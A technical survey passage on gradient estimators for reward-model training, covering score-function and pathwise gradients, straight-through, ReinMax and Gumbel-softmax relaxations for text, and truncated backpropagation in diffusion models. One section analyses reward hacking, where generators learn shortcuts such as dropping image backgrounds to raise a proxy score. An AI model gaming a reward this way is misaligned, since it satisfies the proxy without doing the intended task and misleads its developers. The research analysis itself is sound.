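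A developer can also mix the two estimates, giving weight α to the pathwise estimate and 1 − α to the score-function estimate. If the estimates are independent, the mixture has the least variance at α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁), where V₀ is the variance of the score-function estimate and V₁ that of the pathwise estimate. This formula gives the pathwise estimate a sensible weight of 5% in the ripple example, but 100% in the step example, where the pathwise estimate is useless but has no variance. Suh and colleagues therefore limit α when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance.

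Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed the failures at discontinuities. However, they had to set the tolerance to values from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. Their alternative method compares the spread of the rewards with the spread of the slopes. If the rewards vary a lot but the slopes hardly do, the function probably has a jump between the samples, and the method uses only the score-function gradient. One setting of this method worked for all the tasks from the original paper.

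They also found that bias was not the main difficulty in standard simulated-robot tasks. Weighting by variance separately at each time step, without any check for jumps, gave the best results on a four-legged and a one-legged robot, even with contacts 10 and 50 times stiffer than usual. These results come from physics simulators, so they apply to reward models only by analogy. A neural network whose output is smooth but varies rapidly is more like the ripple, where variance is the problem, and a pass/fail check is more like the step.

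### When sampled outputs score alike

As the first section noted, nearly equal scores for the policy's likely outputs make the objective flat. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows why:

‖∇_θ E[R]‖ ≤ sd(R) · √( E‖∇_θ log π_θ(y)‖² ),

where sd(R) is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's outputs. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax function, which keeps the second factor bounded as long as the network's logits do not change too sharply with its parameters. A small spread of rewards then means a small gradient. The two-answer policy meets the bound exactly. At p = 0.2, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have a standard deviation of 0.008, the second factor is 0.4, and their product is the gradient of 0.0032 given earlier.

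This limit applies to the exact gradient, so neither more samples nor a different unbiased estimator removes it. The limit also depends on the type of policy. For a normal distribution with mean θ, the second factor is 1/σ, which grows as the outputs become more alike. If the reward is the output y itself, the standard deviation of the scores shrinks with σ, but the gradient with respect to θ remains 1. A continuous generator can therefore have a useful gradient even when all its samples score almost the same.

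Razin and colleagues tested the consequences for language models by training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against several reward models. They used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward, in place of human judgments. Five of the proxy reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from other models. A sixth ranked every pair correctly but made the differences between scores smaller. They normalised all the rewards to the same scale, so the remaining differences in variance reflected how well each reward separated the outputs the policy was likely to produce.

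The perfectly accurate proxy had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. The true reward had a variance of only 0.26, and training on it directly did worse than training on one of the proxies in the first couple of epochs. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

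The advantage of a wide spread did not last. In longer runs with a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second set of experiments, a publicly available reward model with high variance but poor accuracy produced the largest gains in proxy reward but not the largest gains in true reward. The correlations from the first experiment are also rough because it used only seven reward sources.

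Sampling often gives no useful gradient when good outputs are rare. If one output in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, a batch of 100 contains no success about 90% of the time. All its scores are then equal, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The score-function gradient is still unbiased, but most batches are uninformative, as they are for the pathwise gradient on a steep ramp.

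### Using reward gradients to propose samples

*Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) combines sampling with backpropagation through the reward model for text. The method uses the reward's gradient to suggest better outputs, then checks them with exact scores. It builds on GRPO, a score-function method that samples a group of outputs for each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline.

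The policy first samples a group of texts. A backward pass through the reward model gives the derivative of the score with respect to each token's one-hot vector, which is used to estimate linearly how replacing any one token with any other would change the score. The method discards replacements to which the policy gives a probability of 0.0001 or less, then computes exact scores for the texts produced by the replacements with the highest estimates. If the best of these texts scores higher than the original, it replaces the original in the group. Because this comparison uses exact scores, an inaccurate derivative can waste a candidate but cannot cause a lower-scoring text to be accepted. GRPO then updates the policy as usual.

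In the experiments, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight tokens to connect the beginning of a story to a later passage. The reward was the log-likelihood that a frozen copy of the model gave to the result, not a score learned from human preferences. Frost Training with groups of 4 used as many forward passes of the reward model as GRPO with groups of 8, plus a backward pass. Renard and colleagues did not match the two methods for running time.

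GRPO and Frost Training finished with similar mean rewards, and GRPO was slightly ahead in some cases. Late in training, however, Frost Training's best of eight samples scored higher than GRPO's on 25 of 30 prompts. On 19 of the 30, all eight GRPO samples had exactly the same score, and such a group would have given GRPO no reward signal. Frost Training had no groups with identical scores. GRPO's best sample just repeated the beginning of the story on 19 prompts.

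Renard and colleagues acknowledge that the update is biased, because the replacement texts do not come from the current policy. If the method turns 35% of the two-answer policy's sampled B answers into A, the share of A in a large group rises from p to q = p + 0.35(1 − p), and the average reward term in the update becomes q(1 − q) instead of p(1 − p). At p = 0.2 this is 0.25 instead of 0.16, so learning starts faster. But with a KL weight of β = 0.5, training converges to p = 0.57, below the true optimum of 0.65. When A is already common, the replacements remove many of the remaining B answers that would have provided contrast. If the method replaced every B, all rewards in the group would be equal and the policy would stop learning from them.

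This toy calculation fits the pattern of faster early progress and greater diversity without a higher mean reward, but it does not prove that the bias caused the pattern. Frost Training suits a developer who wants to draw many samples and keep the best, but the evidence that it raises average quality is weaker.

### Does backpropagation cause more reward hacking?

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward through shortcuts that don't improve the true reward. Papers on image generators often attribute it to backpropagation through the reward model. *Explore or Converge?* (2026), for example, traces reward hacking in diffusion models to "indiscriminate reward backpropagation", which treats all the noise-removal steps alike.

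*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) appears to support this. The researchers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise a learned aesthetic score, using two methods that backpropagate through the reward model, ReFL and DRaFT, and one that uses only its scores, DDPO. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts less well and became much less varied. DDPO never reached a comparable aesthetic score, so it may have caused less damage only because it optimised the proxy less.

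*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) treats PPO and direct backpropagation as two ways to optimise the same KL-regularised objective. Without optimisation and approximation errors, both would reach the same optimum. In theory, then, if the reward model scores garish colours highly, either method should eventually produce them.

The linear reward from earlier in this section shows how the two routes would compare without bias. With the same step size and no KL penalty, both move equally far along c on average, including any part of c that is reward-model error, so they gain the same proxy reward. The score-function run also drifts at random in the other directions. After T steps with N samples each, this drift multiplies its KL divergence from the reference policy by about 1 + d/(NT). With 10,000 dimensions and batches of 100, the divergence is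 twice that of the pathwise run after 100 steps and 10% higher after 1,000. At equal proxy reward, the pathwise policy therefore exploits reward-model error no more than the score-function policy does, and it stays closer to the reference. At equal KL, it has a higher proxy reward but has also moved further along the reward model's errors. A comparison at equal KL could therefore make backpropagation look more harmful simply because it optimises more efficiently.

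Score-only methods also produce reward hacking. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used a form of PPO to train image generators on GenEval, an automatic check that an image contains what the prompt describes. The models often learned to draw the right objects with simplified or missing backgrounds. A KL penalty slowed this, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) notes that earlier work discusses such behaviour in DDPO, and *GARDO* (2025) describes image generators as highly susceptible to reward hacking with both learned and rule-based rewards.

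Conversely, reward gradients do not always lead to visible hacking. *EasyTune* (2026) used them to train models that generate human movement, and its user study on 100 prompts found no signs of hacking, although the method's developers ran the study. Kang and colleagues propose a method that passes reward gradients through one noise-removal step at a time, and they report higher target rewards with diversity preserved. Their method also includes a KL penalty and reuses older samples, so the result does not isolate the effect of the gradient. In *VARD* (2025), the version with a KL penalty resisted hacking better than the version without it.

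Faster optimisation of the same flawed proxy is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the difference. Bias may still add to it in some implementations. A generator without exploration noise can follow small fluctuations in the learned reward that random sampling would average out, and backpropagating through only part of the generation process changes the gradient. Measuring these effects would require comparing both routes at equal proxy reward and also at equal KL, with the same exploration noise. Kang and colleagues' comparison cannot do this at the high aesthetic scores that ReFL and DRaFT reached, because DDPO did not reach them.

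If the proxy is the main cause, changing the reward should help more than changing the estimator. Liang and colleagues found that adding a learned human-preference score to GenEval restored richer backgrounds and delayed the shortcuts. With long enough training, the shortcuts could still dominate, so they also recommend stopping early.

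## Straight-through and relaxed gradients for text and other discrete outputs

Reward backpropagation works for an image generator because a small change in the parameters produces a small change in the picture. Text can't change by small amounts, because a language model outputs discrete tokens. Several methods still backpropagate from a reward model into a language model by replacing the sampling step with a smooth function. These methods may need far fewer samples than the score-function gradient, but for most reward models their average update differs from the exact gradient.

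### Where the chain rule stops

A reward model takes text as a sequence of one-hot vectors, each with a 1 at its token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The first layer multiplies each vector by a table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. Everything after that is smooth, so backpropagation can compute the slope of the score with respect to every entry of a one-hot vector, even though the entries for real text are always 0 or 1.

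The chain breaks one step earlier, between the policy's logits and the one-hot vector. The Gumbel-max trick samples a token by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. With these random numbers fixed, a small change in the logits almost never changes which total is largest, so the derivative of the one-hot vector is zero, as it was for the coin in the first section.

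### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator keeps the real sample in the forward pass and ignores the sampling step in the backward pass. For one token with logits ℓ, it works as follows:

1. Compute the probabilities π = softmax(ℓ).
2. Sample a token from π and write it as a one-hot vector D.
3. Compute the reward model's score for D and the slope g of the score at D.
4. Pass g back to π as if sampling were the identity function, and from there to ℓ through the ordinary derivative of the softmax.

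This takes one line of code, D + π − sg[π], which has the value of D and the derivative of π. The update to logit k is π_k · (g_k − Σ_i π_i g_i), so it raises the logits of tokens whose slope g_k is above the average under π. A single backward pass therefore gives a guess at the value of every token in the vocabulary.

To find the bias, write e_i for the one-hot vector of token i. The exact gradient is

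∇J = Σ_i Σ_j π_j · [ r(e_i) − r(e_j) ] · ∇π_i.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, prove that the average straight-through update is

Σ_i Σ_j π_j · [ ∇r(e_j) · (e_i − e_j) ] · ∇π_i.

Straight-through changes only the term in square brackets, replacing the difference in reward between tokens i and j with a linear extrapolation from token j. This extrapolation is exact if the reward is linear in the one-hot vector and generally wrong otherwise.

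A policy with two outputs shows how much this can matter. Let the output z be 0 or 1, let p = σ(ℓ) be the probability that z = 1, where ℓ is the logit, and let the reward be −(z − 0.45)². The reward is −0.2025 for z = 0 and −0.3025 for z = 1, so the expected reward is −0.2025 − 0.1p. The best policy therefore has p = 0, and the exact gradient with respect to ℓ is −0.1 · p(1 − p).

The straight-through estimator uses the slope −2(z − 0.45), which is 0.9 at z = 0 and −1.1 at z = 1, so at each output the slope points towards the other. If z = 1 has probability p, the average update is p(1 − p) · (0.9 − 2p), which is positive below p = 0.45 and negative above it. Training therefore settles at p = 0.45, with an expected reward of −0.2475. This is 0.045 lower than the reward for always choosing z = 0, a shortfall of almost half the difference in reward between the two outputs.

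This update is the exact gradient of −(p − 0.45)², the score that the reward model would give to the policy's *average* output. An output of 0.45 would get the maximum score of 0, but the policy can only produce 0 or 1. A KL penalty doesn't fix the error. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy at p = 0.5, exact training would end at p = 0.12, while straight-through would still end near 0.45.

The error comes from the reward function's values between 0 and 1, which the policy never produces. The reward −0.2025 − 0.1z gives both outputs the same scores as before, but because it is linear, straight-through finds p = 0. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models*, note that the exact gradient depends only on the scores of real outputs, while estimators of this kind also depend on how the reward function extends between them. The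 comparisons used to train a reward model contain only real texts, so they do not determine that extension.

### ReinMax

Liu and colleagues' correction, ReinMax, replaces the slope at one token with the average of the slopes at both. In the example, the average of 0.9 and −1.1 is −0.1, which equals the difference in reward, so training moves p to 0. Averaging the slopes is the trapezium rule for integrating the slope from one output to the other. The rule is exact when the reward is quadratic, because the slope then changes linearly.

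ReinMax needs to evaluate only the sampled token. It samples D and computes the slope g as before, then averages π and D to get (π + D)/2. It passes g back through the derivative of the softmax at this distribution, doubles the result, and subtracts half the ordinary straight-through update. With two outputs, this multiplies the slope by half the probability of the output that was not sampled. The update is −1.1 · (1 − p)/2 when z = 1 and 0.9 · p/2 when z = 0, and the average is −0.1 · p(1 − p).

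Neural reward models are rarely quadratic, and ReinMax can do worse than straight-through on other shapes. Adding −0.4z²(1 − z) to the reward in the example leaves it unchanged at both outputs and changes it by at most 0.06 between them, but raises the slope at z = 1 by 0.4. The average of the slopes at the two outputs becomes +0.1, so ReinMax moves the policy to p = 1, where it always produces the worse output. Straight-through stops at p = 0.56.

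A steep classifier causes a different error. The reward σ(20(z − 0.5)) is almost 0 at z = 0 and almost 1 at z = 1, but its slope at both points is only 0.0009, so straight-through and ReinMax underestimate the difference in reward by a factor of about 1,100. The estimated reward gradient still moves the policy in the right direction, but a KL penalty of ordinary strength would outweigh it.

### Relaxed samples and their temperature

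Gumbel-softmax changes the forward pass as well. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from the Gumbel-max trick and replace the choice of the largest total with a softmax:

1. For each token, draw u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the Gumbel noise G_i = −log(−log u_i).
2. Compute the weights y_i = exp((ℓ_i + G_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ℓ_j + G_j)/τ).
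3. Use these weights to average the token embeddings, and give the blend to the reward model in place of a token.
4. Backpropagate through the whole calculation.

The temperature τ sets how far the blend y is from a real token. Near τ = 0, one weight is almost 1 and the rest are almost 0, while at a high temperature all the weights are nearly equal. For fixed noise, y is a smooth function of the logits, so the pathwise gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected score of the blends, not of real outputs.

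In the two-output example at τ = 1, this relaxed objective peaks at p ≈ 0.38, where the blends score −0.08 on average, although no real output scores above −0.2025. The peak moves to p ≈ 0.23 at τ = 0.2, and to the correct answer, p = 0, at τ ≤ 0.1.

Lower temperatures make the gradient noisier because the weights respond to the logits only when two totals are nearly tied, and that response is proportional to 1/τ. At p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, a single-sample estimate of the gradient has a standard deviation of 0.42, about 17 times the magnitude of the exact gradient, −0.025. The steep ramp in the previous section has the same problem. Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it during training to a small value above zero.

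The straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax picks the token with the largest weight for the forward pass and uses the derivative of y for the backward pass. The code is D + y − sg[y]. The reward model then scores only real tokens, but the method still relies on the slope at a single token. Temperature again controls the bias. When τ is low, only near-ties contribute, and either token is equally likely to win one, so the slopes at both tokens receive equal weight and the average update approaches ReinMax's. In the example, the method gives p ≈ 0.43 at τ = 1 and p = 0 below about τ = 0.07.

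| Method | Where p settles | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0 | −0.2025 |
| Straight-through | 0.45 | −0.2475 |
| ReinMax | 0 | −0.2025 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.38 | −0.240 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ = 0.2 | 0.23 | −0.226 |
| Gumbel-softmax, τ below 0.1 | 0 | −0.2025 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ = 1 | 0.43 | −0.246 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, τ below 0.07 | 0 | −0.2025 |

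Liu and colleagues recommend temperatures of 1 or less for straight-through Gumbel-softmax. For plain straight-through, where the temperature affects only the softmax used in the backward pass, they recommend 1 or more.

Most of the early evidence for relaxed samples comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Jang and colleagues trained them with categorical codes on images of handwritten digits and measured a loss of 101.5 for Gumbel-softmax, 107.8 for its straight-through version, 110.6 for the score-function gradient and 110.9 for plain straight-through. These results don't carry over directly to reward models, because the network that reconstructs the image trains on blended codes and can adapt to them, while a frozen reward model can't.

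### The noise in ReinMax and its 2026 successors

ReinMax has less bias than straight-through but more noise. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, trace the noise to the halfway distribution, which changes with every sampled token. In a partly trained autoencoder, they measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through. Replacing the sampled token in the halfway distribution with the most likely one reduced ReinMax's standard deviation to 2.9, but made the bias too large for the method to be useful.

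The two-output example behaves in much the same way. At p = 0.1 the exact gradient is −0.009. The standard deviation of a single-sample estimate is 0.054 with straight-through, 0.16 with ReinMax, and 0.024 with the score-function gradient using the mean reward as its baseline. The score-function estimate is the least noisy because it uses the actual difference in reward, 0.1, while the other two use slopes about ten times as large.

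Wang and Bui offer two variants of ReinMax. ReinMax-Rao replaces the noisy term with an average of straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimates over several draws of the noise consistent with the sampled token. ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy term but subtracts a correlated quantity and adds back an estimate of its mean. Both trained autoencoders better than ReinMax, although both are more biased in practice. Computing the average also makes them about three times slower than the simpler estimators. Wang and Bui tried other second-order methods for reducing the bias further and found them ineffective.

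Gourevitch and colleagues build a different relaxation, REDGE, from diffusion models. It starts from Gaussian noise and denoises it in a few steps into a nearly one-hot vector. For a distribution over tokens, each denoising step has a closed-form formula, so the method needs no extra network. With a single step, REDGE is identical to straight-through, and a variant called ReinDGE is identical to ReinMax. The noise level just before the final step acts as a temperature, and they prove that the gradient vanishes as that level goes to zero.

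Their experiments show how much the shape of the reward matters. In one, the estimators steered a generator that filled in Sudoku grids. The objective was quadratic, penalising the squared difference between the number of times each digit appeared in a row, column or block and the required count of one. The generator solved about 1% of 1,000 puzzles unaided and 89% with REDGE. The best older estimators reached the mid-80s, and straight-through did substantially worse.

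The other experiment used a learned reward, the neural network CLIP's score for how well an image matches a caption. The image generator represented each image as 576 discrete codes, each with 16,384 possible values. Straight-through performed about as well as REDGE, and both scored far higher than ReinMax. ReinMax's correction, which is designed for quadratic rewards, lost its advantage here, perhaps because CLIP is not quadratic or because of the added noise. The experiment cannot separate the two causes. It also adjusted the logits for each image instead of training a policy, and it compared the methods by the same CLIP score that they optimised.

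### Blended tokens as inputs to a reward model

With Gumbel-softmax, the reward model has to score vectors that were absent from its training data. A blend of half "excellent" and half "terrible" is a point between two embeddings, and neither human judgements nor the training loss determines what score it should get. If the reward model scores blends highly, training can raise the relaxed objective by keeping the policy's probability spread across tokens. The gain disappears when the policy has to produce real tokens, as it would at p = 0.38 in the example.

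A blended embedding is also ambiguous. Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SofT-GRPO* that a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, so the token embeddings are linearly dependent. Different mixtures of tokens can therefore produce the same vector, and any reward model must give them the same score. Zheng and colleagues prefer Gumbel-softmax to adding Gaussian noise directly to the embeddings because its samples stay close to real tokens, while the added noise may produce vectors that no mixture of tokens could.

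Zheng and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to reason in blended tokens and then write the answer in ordinary ones. Average accuracy on the first attempt was 0.13 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and the share of problems solved within 32 attempts was 2.19 points higher. The update used a score-function gradient on the Gumbel noise, and a program checked the final answers. No reward model had to score a blend, so the results provide little evidence about how a learned reward model would handle one.

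The straight-through versions avoid blended inputs in the forward pass, but they still use slopes that point from real tokens towards blends. These slopes can be useful. Frost Training uses them only to propose tokens, then scores the new texts exactly. With this method, Renard and colleagues found that replacements chosen by slope from among plausible tokens improved the best score in a group, while random replacements did not. Straight-through methods don't check the slopes against exact scores, so an inaccurate slope goes directly into the update.

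The reward model must also have an embedding for each token in the policy's vocabulary, because the weights in a blend refer to those tokens. A reward model with a different vocabulary, or one that developers can reach only through a service that accepts text, will not work.

### Errors that multiply along a sequence

A token generated by a language model affects the reward directly, as input to the reward model, and indirectly, because the policy conditions every later token on it. The indirect path runs through the policy network, so the straight-through gradient is no longer exact even when the reward is linear.

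Straight-through can give almost no credit to a token that almost completely determines the reward. Suppose the policy produces two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reward is the value of the second. If the first token is a, the second is 1 with probability σ(20(a − 0.5)), so it nearly always copies the first. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the expected reward by 0.9999, but straight-through uses the derivative of this probability at a = 0 or a = 1, which is 0.0009.

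These errors multiply along longer paths. If the substitute derivative is 10% too large at every step, a path through 64 tokens contributes about 450 times what it should to the gradient. If it is 10% too small, the path contributes about a thousandth of what it should. A developer can cut these paths with a stop-gradient, but then the update ignores an early token's influence on later ones.

The theory is of little help here. Liu and colleagues' bias results concern a single discrete variable, and Gourevitch and colleagues assume that all positions are independent given the parameters. This independence assumption holds within one step of many discrete diffusion models but not for the successive tokens of a language model.

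### Experiments with learned rewards

*Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (Wang, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents DRAKES, an early attempt to train a discrete generator this way. The generator starts from a fully masked sequence and fills it in over many steps. DRAKES applies Gumbel-softmax at each step, usually at a low temperature, and backpropagates the reward through the entire process. The reward models predicted how strongly a piece of DNA would activate a gene and how stable a protein would be.

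To prevent reward hacking and keep the sequences natural, Wang and colleagues add a KL penalty for moving away from the pretrained generator. They prove that the optimum of this objective has the same closed form as in the first section. The proof is for discrete sequences, but the algorithm follows the gradient for blended ones, so the result holds for the algorithm only to the extent that the temperature is low.

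Wang and colleagues report that DRAKES produced effective DNA and protein designs. They compared it with methods that steer a fixed generator during sampling and with fine-tuning on high-reward examples. They call a design "natural" if it is probable under the pretrained generator, a standard that is more independent than the reward but still a model's estimate. The method also suits sequence design better than text, because DNA has four letters and proteins have twenty, while a language model has tens of thousands of tokens.

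*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) is the most direct test for language models. Nel trained Qwen3-4B to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with up to 64 new tokens per review. The reward model was a copy of the network with a small classifier on top, trained on 5,000 labelled reviews, and it classified more than 90% of held-out reviews correctly. Each method ran for 250 steps with a batch size of 16 and a KL weight of 0.1. To save memory, GRADE kept only the 256 most likely tokens at each position, so the reward gradient could not directly raise the probability of any other token.

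| Method | Mean reward on test prompts | Spread of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| GRADE with plain Gumbel-softmax | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |

The straight-through version scored highest by a wide margin. Nel attributes this to its steady gradients, whose spread was less than a tenth of REINFORCE's. But the spread means little without the size of the average gradient, and a classifier that is nearly flat at real texts would produce small, steady gradients whether or not they were accurate. Nel also argues that, under mild conditions on the reward, the relaxed gradient never has a higher variance than the plain score-function gradient. The two-output example contradicts this, since at p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05 the relaxed gradient has a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.13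 for the score-function gradient without a baseline.

The plain Gumbel-softmax run supports the worry about blended inputs. Its reward stayed around 0.35 during training, when the reward model scored blends, but reached 0.59 in the test, when the reward model scored real text. The straight-through version's reward was nearly the same in both, at about 0.75 in training and 0.76 in the test. The plain version's gradients also sometimes exploded, with norms above 200, as one might expect when derivatives multiply over dozens of tokens.

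The baselines are weak. REINFORCE stayed very close to the reference policy, so its 0.617 may be near the untrained model's score, which the results table omits. PPO scored lower than REINFORCE and may have made the model worse. The methods ran for the same number of steps, but GRADE took about two hours and REINFORCE about one. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training, not from repeated runs, so they don't show how much the ranking would vary between runs.

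Nel planned to lower the temperature τ from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but the runs stopped after 250, when τ had reached only 1.82. The best result therefore comes from a temperature well above the range that Liu and colleagues recommend, and the bias can be large at such temperatures. This may not have mattered here, because many different words make a review more positive. A task that depends on one exact token, such as a negation or a digit, would be a harder test.

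Nel measured success by the same score that the training maximised. The straight-through policy reached a KL divergence of about 10 to 12 from the reference policy, far more than the REINFORCE policy did, so it had much more opportunity to exploit the classifier. Its reviews may be more positive, or they may contain phrases that this classifier overrates. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by scoring the reviews with a second classifier, trained on other reviews, and having people rate their fluency.

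## Truncated gradients in image and video generators

Pictures and videos are continuous, so a developer can backpropagate from a reward model into an image generator without the substitutes that text requires. But the computation is long, because a diffusion model runs the same network dozens of times to make one picture and the exact pathwise gradient passes through every run. Most training code stops the gradient partway, and where it stops affects what the generator learns.

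### The gradient of a denoising chain

Let x_T be the array of random noise that a diffusion model starts from, and x_0 the finished image T steps later, where T is often 25 to 50. At step t a network ε_θ estimates the noise in the current array, and a fixed formula, the sampler, removes some of it:

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t + b_t · ε_θ(x_t, t) + c_t · (fresh noise).

The choice of sampler determines the coefficients. Some samplers, such as DDIM, add no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the image.

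Every step uses the same parameters θ, so the exact gradient of the reward is a sum of T terms, one per step. The term for step t begins with the effect of θ on the network's output at that step. This effect then travels through the remaining steps, and each remaining step s multiplies it by

a_s + b_s · ∂ε_θ(x_s, s)/∂x_s.

The a_s part is a direct path that carries the array forward. The other part is a path through the network.

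The gradient terms for early steps need the most memory. Gradient checkpointing reduces memory use by storing only the input to each step and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, as is usually assumed, a 50-step update with checkpointing takes about four times as much compute as generating the image.

The early terms are also unstable, because a product of many factors can become very large. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) found that the gradient exploded as they backpropagated through more of the 50 steps of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Capping the gradient's length at a very small value helped a lot, but backpropagating through all 50 steps still did worse than backpropagating through fewer. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024),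 in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, saw the same rapid growth in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from about 15 steps onwards.

### Which paths each shortcut keeps

Clark and colleagues call full backpropagation DRaFT. Their shortcut, DRaFT-K, puts a stop-gradient on the array just before the last K steps, which keeps the exact gradient terms for those steps and drops the rest. DRaFT-1 therefore keeps only the parameters' direct effect on the final denoising step.

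DRaFT-LV (low variance) also trains only the final step but uses each image several times. It adds a little noise back to the finished image, repeats the final step, and adds the resulting reward gradient to the total. With two repeats, it learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1 for roughly 10% more compute. The repeats reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, but the bias remains because the terms for earlier steps are still missing.

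ReFL, an older method, stops generation at a random step near the end. It applies a stop-gradient to the array at that point, runs the network once to predict the clean image, and scores the prediction. The gradient flows only through this prediction. Because the remaining steps never run, the reward model scores a rougher image than the generator would finally produce. The update is therefore based on the scores of predictions, which can differ from the scores of final outputs. If generation can stop only at the last step, ReFL is identical to DRaFT-1.

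AlignProp chooses at random which steps to train. According to Wu and colleagues, it trains half the steps on average and favours those near the finished image. If the cut-off is equally likely to fall at any of the T steps, and every step from there on is trained, the last step contributes to every update and the first to only one in T on average. The average update therefore contains every term of the exact gradient but gives the early terms too little weight. Dividing each term by its probability of being included would remove this bias, but it would also multiply the first step's term, often the most unstable one, by T whenever it appeared.

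DRTune, Wu and colleagues' own method, puts a stop-gradient on the network's input at every step, replacing ε_θ(x_t, t) with ε_θ(sg[x_t], t). The gradient factor for each later step becomes a known constant, a_s. The effect of an early step on the image can then be computed by multiplying these constants, without a backward pass through the later runs of the network. DRTune can therefore train a few steps spread evenly over the whole chain. It also uses ReFL's early stop.

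The gradient along the path that DRTune drops can be large. Let α_t be the weight of the clean image in x_t, which rises from near 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end. With the DDIM sampler, the constants from x_t to the finished image x_0 multiply to 1/α_t. If every pixel in the training data were an independent standard normal number, sampling with a perfect denoiser would leave x_t almost unchanged, so a small change in x_t would reach x_0 at about its original size. At α_t = 0.2, DRTune would compute the effect of that change as five times its true size, and DRaFT-1 would compute it as zero.

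| Method | Steps whose terms survive | Path from those steps to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | All | Exact |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | Exact |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, with several noise draws | Exact for each repeated step |
| ReFL | One random late step | A one-step prediction replaces the remaining steps |
| AlignProp | A random selection, mostly late | Through the later steps |
| DRTune | A few, evenly spaced | The direct path only, with an early stop |

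### A two-step example

Truncation changes where training ends, even in a generator with two steps and one parameter, θ. The first step gives x_1 = θ and the second gives x_0 = x_1 + 0.5θ, so both use θ. The reward is −(x_0 − 1)²/2, which is highest at x_0 = 1, and a penalty of θ²/4 pulls θ toward its starting value of 0.

Since x_0 = 1.5θ, the exact gradient is 1.5(1 − 1.5θ) − 0.5θ. It is zero at θ = 0.545, where x_0 = 0.818. A stop-gradient on x_1 removes the first step's contribution and leaves 0.5(1 − 1.5θ) − 0.5θ, which is zero at θ = 0.4, where x_0 = 0.6. The shift formula from the second section gives θ = 0.479 instead, because it assumes a constant bias, but here the bias grows as θ falls.

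Truncation divides the reward gradient by three in this example but does not change the penalty's gradient. Training therefore ends at the point the exact gradient would reach with a penalty three times as strong. Without a penalty, both updates would reach x_0 = 1, but the truncated one would take longer.

The result is much worse when the two steps have opposite effects on x_0. Let x_0 = x_1 − 0.5θ. Raising θ by 1 now raises x_0 by 1 through the first step and lowers it by 0.5 through the second, for a net rise of 0.5. The exact reward gradient is 0.5(1 − 0.5θ). The truncated gradient includes only the second step and is −0.5(1 − 0.5θ), equal in size but opposite in sign. With the penalty, exact training ends at θ = 0.667. Truncated training moves θ from 0 to −2, where x_0 = −1, twice as far from the target as at the start. Without the penalty, truncated training would decrease θ without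 limit.

Random truncation keeps one step or both with equal probability, and θ ends between the values reached by the other two updates. In the second case, the two possible reward gradients cancel on average, so θ stays near 0 and the generator learns nothing from the reward.

| Update | x_0 = x_1 + 0.5θ: final x_0 | Objective | x_0 = x_1 − 0.5θ: final x_0 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.818 | −0.091 | 0.333 | −0.333 |
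| Random truncation | 0.75 | −0.094 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Last step only | 0.6 | −0.12 | −1 | −3 |

The sign flips whenever the last step's coefficient lies between −1 and 0, meaning the last step has a smaller effect than the first, in the opposite direction. A real generator has millions of shared parameters, and this conflict may affect only some directions in parameter space. Clark and colleagues found that the DRaFT-1 gradient was almost at right angles to gradients through more than 30 steps.

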